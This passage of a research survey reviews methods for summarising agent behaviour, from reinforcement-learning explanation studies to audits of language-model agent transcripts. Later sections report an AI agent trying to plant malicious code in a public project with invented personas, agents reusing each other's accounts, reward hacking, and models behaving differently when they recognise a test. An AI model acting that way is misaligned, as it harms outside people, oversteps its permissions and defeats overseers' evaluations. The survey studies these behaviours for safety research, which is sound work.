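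Septon and colleagues divided participants into four groups. Two groups saw states picked by HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw states drawn at random from the agent's recordings, which were mostly common situations. One group of each kind also saw the bars. After excluding careless responses, the researchers had 127 participants for a highway game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent valued more, or that it was indifferent.

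The bars significantly improved answers in both games. Without them, HIGHLIGHTS states helped in Pac-Man but not on the highway. With them, HIGHLIGHTS states were no better overall than randomly drawn ones. The researchers thought the combination might still help when an agent only slightly preferred one reward, and described two such cases:

| Material | Correct about a driver that slightly preferred speed | Correct about a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts |
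|---|---|---|
| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

These figures give only weak support for combining the two. On the highway, the confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap considerably. In Pac-Man, even the best group did no better than chance, which was 33% with three possible answers.

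The main result is more convincing, partly because people with the bars did better despite seeing less of the agent's behaviour. They saw still images, while the others saw short videos. But the bars nearly gave away the answer, since they showed the same rewards that participants had to rank. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. We don't know whether the bars would help someone predict what a car will do in heavy traffic.

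### Turning runs into written descriptions

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to write summaries of an agent's behaviour. A program first described each observation and action in a sentence, for example where the key was or that the agent moved forward. The researchers gave the model 50 complete runs in this form, generated ten summaries, and represented each as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They kept the summary that ranked fifth in closeness to the average, because the closest ones tended to be vague and the most distant ones too specific.

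Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the model's text for six of the agents. Each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary. The model's text covered 81% of the points in the students' summaries, and the students judged 82% of its points correct, with partial matches counting half in both figures. Some of the apparent errors may have been true, because the model had 50 runs to work from rather than two minutes of video. But for one agent, every student who checked the text rejected the claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls", which is hard to establish from movements.

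Admoni and colleagues had 192 people match summaries to agents. Those who read the text did not do significantly better or worse than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for any of the three agents. With about 96 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can also explain single actions. The method fits a decision tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, then gives a language model only the rules that lead to the action in question. In one example, a rescue robot moves east, and its next move depends on its strategy. The robot is probably searching if the rules mostly concern unexplored rooms, or clearing a path to victims if they mostly concern rubble.

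One experiment compared giving GPT-4 the rules with giving it a sequence of states and actions. For a searching robot in ambiguous situations, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 90% of cases with the rules and 5% with the sequence. But when a robot that preferred rescuing was pursuing a short-term goal, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with the rules and 75% with the sequence. Each figure comes from only 20 cases. People also predicted the agent's actions more accurately after reading explanations based on the rules, but they had trouble spotting invented facts in explanations. A fluent description could therefore spread a mistake that viewers might have noticed in a video.

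### Summarising several agents at once

When several robots work together, separate videos of each one can hide how they cooperate. Suppose two robots divide three jobs between them and never start on the same one. Each robot starts with job A in 40% of runs, job B in 30% and job C in 30%. Someone who looks up each robot's most likely first job will wrongly expect both to start with A.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a joint run as a diagram of jobs. Each box shows a job and the robots that did it, and an arrow from one box to another means the first job came earlier. If no path of arrows connects two jobs, you can't tell from the robots' separate records which came first. For the study, the researchers turned the diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules. They showed the three most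 common plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred.

Twenty people, mostly students, answered questions using these joint summaries and using separate graphs, one for each robot. The questions covered which robots could do a job, which were most likely to do it, and whether one job had to come before another. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the joint summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference.

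In a further study with 21 people, Boggess and colleagues tested written answers to questions such as "When do these robots complete this job?" These answers distinguish conditions that must hold from those that may matter, whereas the baseline presents every condition as certain. People made significantly better predictions with the more cautious answers and took no longer to respond. This gives some support for describing uncertainty to viewers, though the two versions also differed in how they combined information from several robots.

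### When people like one summary and do better with another

Most of these researchers also asked people how confident they were or what they thought of the explanations. The answers often did not match how well people performed.

| Comparison | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement clips against separate summaries, Frogger | Better at picking the stronger player | No significant difference in confidence or satisfaction |
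| Reward bars against videos, highway | Better at identifying what the agent values | No difference in confidence or satisfaction |
| Written summary against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video | No significant difference in matching agents | 75.5% preferred the text |
| Joint summary of robots against separate graphs | 4.25 correct out of six, against 3.1 | Higher for completeness only, out of seven scales |
| Answers with uncertain conditions against answers without | Better on all three kinds of question | Higher on all seven scales |

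People don't always prefer the summaries they learn more from, and they can strongly prefer one that doesn't measurably help them. In the *SySLLM* study, participants rated the written summaries higher than the video summaries on every scale, including accuracy and usefulness. Their average preference was 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the strongest preference for text. But they had already watched two minutes of the agent before rating either summary, so another video may have seemed repetitive, while the text offered something new.

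With the text summary, participants also had less to interpret themselves. One participant noticed the agent turning at odd moments in the video and was pleased that the summary explained why. But the language model was given only the agent's observations and actions, so its explanation was a guess. Viewers might find any explanation that fits the behaviour equally satisfying, and they may have no way to tell whether it is right.

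People may also rate information highly because it agrees with them. In a pilot, Narayan noticed that participants often found tests more informative when the results confirmed what they already believed. This tendency would be a serious problem for varied sets of runs, whose main purpose is to show viewers behaviour they didn't expect.

The joint summaries got significantly higher ratings only for completeness, even though Boggess and colleagues told the 20 participants their scores before asking for ratings. The researchers suggest that participants may have liked the familiar flowchart layout of the separate graphs. The further study shows that ratings and performance can improve together, but the results in the table are not enough to reliably infer one from the other.

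We can't tell from viewers' preferences which summary helps people understand the policy. Preferences still matter to a company that wants its staff to use a summary, because even a very informative one is useless if nobody watches it.

Viewers can also do well on one measure of understanding and poorly on another. One of the three agents in the *SySLLM* study acted at random. A viewer could recognise it from the way it kept opening and closing a door, but nobody could reliably predict its next move. A viewer might also be able to predict an agent's actions in ordinary states without knowing which of two similar agents they were watching. Researchers should therefore test the decision that viewers will have to make.

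### Using these findings with generated runs

The difference between inferring goals and copying examples should also apply to generated sets, because it concerns how people reason, though how often they reason each way may change. An agent that heads steadily for a target encourages viewers to think about goals, but one that stands still in a strange position gives them little evidence of a goal. Researchers could test this by showing one group ten complete runs from REACT and another group shorter clips from many more starting states, with the same total viewing time.

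The advantage of seeing two policies in the same situation should also apply to generated trajectories, where such comparisons are easy to arrange. A simulator can start both policies from any state, whereas recordings may contain no situation that both agents met. REACT searches separately for each policy, so its sets don't provide this comparison. A modified search could look for starting states from which two policies behave most differently. The study by Solomon and colleagues suggests that this would help viewers, but it used a small collection of boards and a known score.

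Reward bars are less certain to help. A network can produce them for any state, but its estimates are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar states, which generated sets are often meant to include. In those states, the bars could show why the agent makes a mistake, since it acts on the estimates even when they are wrong. But viewers might also take the bars as a correct forecast of what will happen. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

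The language model in the *SySLLM* study summarised 50 ordinary runs, so its claims that an agent did something frequently had a reasonable basis. If it were given ten runs that a search had chosen for variety, it would also need counts from a random sample to support such claims.

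## Sets of transcripts from language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by writing messages and tool calls. A tool call is a command to other software, such as to look up or cancel a booking. The agent's trajectory is the transcript of everything it wrote and received. The policy is the model together with its standing instructions, and the state is the conversation so far plus whatever the tools have changed.

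Generating a varied set of runs is harder for a language-model agent than for an agent on a grid. A starting situation has no coordinates, so a person or another model has to write it. Two runs can follow the same plan in different words, so a useful distance between them has to reflect meaning. The transcripts are also long. One game of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, can fill 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person would need roughly 25 hours to read ten such games. Another language model therefore often reads the transcripts first, as in the *SySLLM* study, and its mistakes can mislead the person who relies on it.

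### Branching a conversation at a chosen point

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, test customer-service agents on simulated customers. Their tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark with an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Researchers usually repeat each task from the beginning. This wastes effort on near-identical openings, and the simulated customers tend to be cooperative, so they rarely test the agent with an awkward reply. The alternative, called DIVERT, works as follows:

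1. Run some complete conversations and save the full state before each customer message, including the company's database.
2. Have a language model pick the customer message that would change the agent's behaviour most if it were different.
3. Generate three replacement messages that keep the customer's original aim.
4. Keep the replacement that is least similar in meaning to the original.
5. Restore the saved state, insert the new message and let the agent continue to the end.

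To measure similarity in step 4, a small neural network turns each message u into a list of numbers φ(u), and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists:

sim(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v) / (‖φ(u)‖ ‖φ(v)‖)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In one example, an airline customer had no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly refused to cancel the reservation. DIVERT replaced the customer's message with one giving an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

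Nakash and colleagues compared versions of the method with a budget of 12 trajectories per task. The agent and the simulated customer both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The figures are averages over the three companies.

| Trajectories | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs and 4 branches, without steering the customer | 15.1 | 75 |
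| The same, with a new customer message written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

DIVERT found failures with less computation, but more than half of the improvement came from branching alone, which avoids regenerating the same opening. Branches also share any mistake made before they split. If the agent has already changed the wrong booking, several branches may fail because of that one error, and each counts as a separate failure.

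The number of failing tasks, which avoids this double counting, rose only from 78 to 81. There was little room for improvement, since each company had about 93 tasks on average. The steered messages accounted for most of the increase, and choosing the least similar message added just one task. But choosing that message did make the conversations more varied. In a separate check, the rest of the conversation had an average similarity to the original of 0.74 after the least similar of the three messages and 0.85 after the most similar.

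The simulated customer may cause some failures. A language model judged that 28% of the ordinary customer messages in the airline tasks did not pursue the customer's assigned aim, compared with 25% of the replacement messages. The steering therefore doesn't seem to have made customers less likely to pursue their aims, but someone reading a failed transcript still has to check whether the customer or the agent caused the failure.

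### Summarising 900 games in stages

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy and studied how its behaviour changed over 25 batches of training. One model summarised 36 games from each batch, cutting each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. It then condensed the 36 summaries into a single 10,000-token summary of the batch, about 1/180 the length of the original games. A second model read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses, one of which was that the agent increasingly concentrated on attacking Germany.

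They also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a neural network's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to one kind of text. They ran a separate language model over the transcripts and looked for features that became stronger or weaker as the agent's training went on. Another model then grouped related features into hypotheses. The features in one group responded to the agent adopting royal titles and referring to Napoleon.

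Yan and colleagues checked the hypotheses in three ways:

- Three experts who had helped to build the training environment rated whether each hypothesis was helpful and easy to apply.
- Three language models saw two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late, and said which came later. They did this with and without the hypothesis.
- Thirty-two people did the same task for a smaller number of hypotheses.

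| Source of hypotheses | Experts' average rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts liked the summaries' hypotheses best, but these were the least useful for telling early play from late play. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. One summary hypothesis, about Germany, raised this to 89%, but the other five lowered it. When people read that the agent had less and less trouble submitting its orders, none of their answers were right. The 277 responses average only about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual percentages are very uncertain.

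The test also put the summaries at a disadvantage. One hypothesis from the summaries was that the agent became less likely to be eliminated early in the game, which a reader can hardly judge from 250 tokens. Yan and colleagues suspect that longer excerpts would help. A fairer test would ask people the same question after giving them whole games or summaries of whole games.

A high score also shows only that a behaviour is easy to recognise, not that it became more common, because the researchers deliberately picked one excerpt that showed it. Suppose royal titles appear in 2% of excerpts throughout training. If the late excerpt always contains a title and the early one is random, a reader who falsely believes that titles become more common will nearly always identify the late excerpt correctly. Yan and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the models' test with two random excerpts.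 The average improvement was about the same, at 7 to 8 percentage points.

They also added ten of the grouped-feature hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 from ten games in each condition. However, if the spreads they give are standard deviations, that p-value is consistent with twenty games per condition, and ten games would give a p-value slightly above 0.05.

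Reading transcripts this way revealed that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages, because it earned a small reward for each message it sent. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The researchers confirmed both habits by searching the transcripts for matching text.

### Which runs to give a model reader

If a model reads the runs first, the choice of runs affects its conclusions. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, studied this with policies that were small controllers, such as a formula for balancing a pole on a moving cart. One language model proposed the numbers in the controller, the program ran it 20 times, and a critic model looked at evidence from the runs and suggested better numbers. Both roles used the same 20-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried three kinds of evidence, with these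 results over 1,000 revisions per game for each kind:

| What the critic saw | Average change in CartPole score | CartPole revisions that made things worse | Average change in Pong score | Pong revisions that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run with a return close to the average | +16.0 | 29.3% | +0.64 | 28.8% |
| The best, median and worst runs | +5.6 | 30.4% | +0.16 | 32.3% |
| The median run, with statistics for all 20 | +45.3 | 13.7% | +0.87 | 12.4% |

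The maximum score is 500 in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and 3 in this version of Pong. The median run with statistics also gave the highest average reward of the three formats in eight of the ten environments. In the other two, the three-run format was ahead by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Abu Hara and colleagues blame the poor results of the three-run format on what they call salience bias, the critic's tendency to give too much weight to the worst run. In one round of Pong, the controller averaged 2.95 out of 3, but its worst run scored 2.0. The critic treated that run as a sign of a general fault and changed six numbers, after which the average fell to 0.15.

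A harmful revision counted as a case of this bias if the critic mentioned the worst run and that run was worse than the median. In CartPole, 233 of 304 harmful revisions (76.6%) met these conditions. To show that attention to the worst run caused the harm, we would also need to know how often the critic mentioned it before making a good revision. If it did so equally often, the 76.6% would be little evidence that this attention caused the harm.

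The best format also included an instruction to leave a strong controller almost unchanged, so its results can't be attributed to the statistics alone. The method reportedly remained competitive without this rule. Seeing the worst run wasn't always harmful. In rounds of Pong where the worst run scored the same as the median, and so showed a typical problem, the three-run format raised the score by 0.62 on average.

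A model that summarises a varied set of transcripts could make the same mistake. Printing beside each failure how often it occurs might help both the model and human viewers. However, Abu Hara and colleagues tested only one model as the critic.

### How easily ten transcripts miss a rare action

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

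If we pool all the models, ten new runs at the same rate would miss this behaviour with a probability of

(112/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

It would take about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But pooling the runs hides a large difference between models. Of the ten runs that showed the behaviour, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At these rates, a sample of ten runs would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time with Mythos 5 and 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the second figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single run that showed the behaviour.

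The runs were not independent, so all these figures are rough. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. A Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in one sustained effort. A new batch of runs without those leftovers could have a lower rate.

AISI discovered the behaviour through its security monitoring rather than by reading a sample of transcripts. The monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then searched all the runs with automated scans and expert readers. For rare and serious actions, an alarm that covers every run is a better safeguard than a small set of transcripts, however varied, although someone has to know what should set it off.

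### Auditors that write the situations

Researchers can also write scenarios that are likely to provoke rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* is an open-source tool that does this with three models. An auditor model receives a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a scenario. It then writes the user's messages and simulated tool outputs, and the model under test responds to them. A judge model scores and summarises the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development and version 3.0 was released.

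The seeds play a similar role to REACT's starting cells, except that people choose them for the behaviour they might provoke. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds, on topics including collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts for each model tested. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separately scored every transcript on traits such as deceiving the user.

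Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary, so they don't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

Using several auditors and judges makes the results less dependent on the quirks of any one model. Anthropic's researchers also read some transcripts to find out why scores had changed, but the release doesn't compare the judges' scores with human readers' scores. The judges could therefore all make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

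One way to check a reader is to see whether it finds known cases. After four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations of Claude, Anthropic scanned for others. The scan found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If its designers had those four in mind, the result is even weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

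### When a model recognises the test

A model may notice that a generated scenario is artificial and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic tried to reduce it in *Petri 2.0* by rewriting unrealistic seeds and adding a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a new version if the message is implausible. On Claude models, the changes together lowered the rate at which models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. Rewriting the seeds alone lowered it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone lowered it by 37.2%.

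These are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them how often the models still recognised a test. A fall of 47.3% could take the rate from 80% to 42%, or from 4% to 2%. Anthropic also refined its changes only to reduce cases where a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. It expects the changes to reduce unstated recognition too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism more directly, by how hard it was to distinguish Petri transcripts from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the transcripts' "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. If this works like a head-to-head comparison, transcripts indistinguishable from real ones would score 50%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly,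 so greater realism doesn't always alter the behaviour being studied.

Audit results could be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 40% of scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate would be 3%. If more realistic scenarios cut recognition to 21%, the measured rate would rise to about 4%, although the model had not changed.

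Looking only at transcripts where the model doesn't mention a test is only a partial solution, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that seem real may also be less tempting. Anthropic found a related problem when it made scenarios more realistic. Several models took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, probably because the opportunities came later in the conversation, among mundane details, and the models missed or ignored them.

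A model that thinks nothing is real may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, which makes its behaviour look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that their actions were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. Its rate of 10 in 122 therefore can't be applied to ordinary use, especially because the developers' safeguards against misuse were switched off and some instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution.

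A generated transcript still shows what a model can do, as long as the scenario could arise in practice. Researchers could get closer to ordinary use by starting from real conversations, with users' permission, and branching them as DIVERT does. The beginning of each transcript would then be real, and researchers could compare how often the model misbehaves after the original message and after its replacement.
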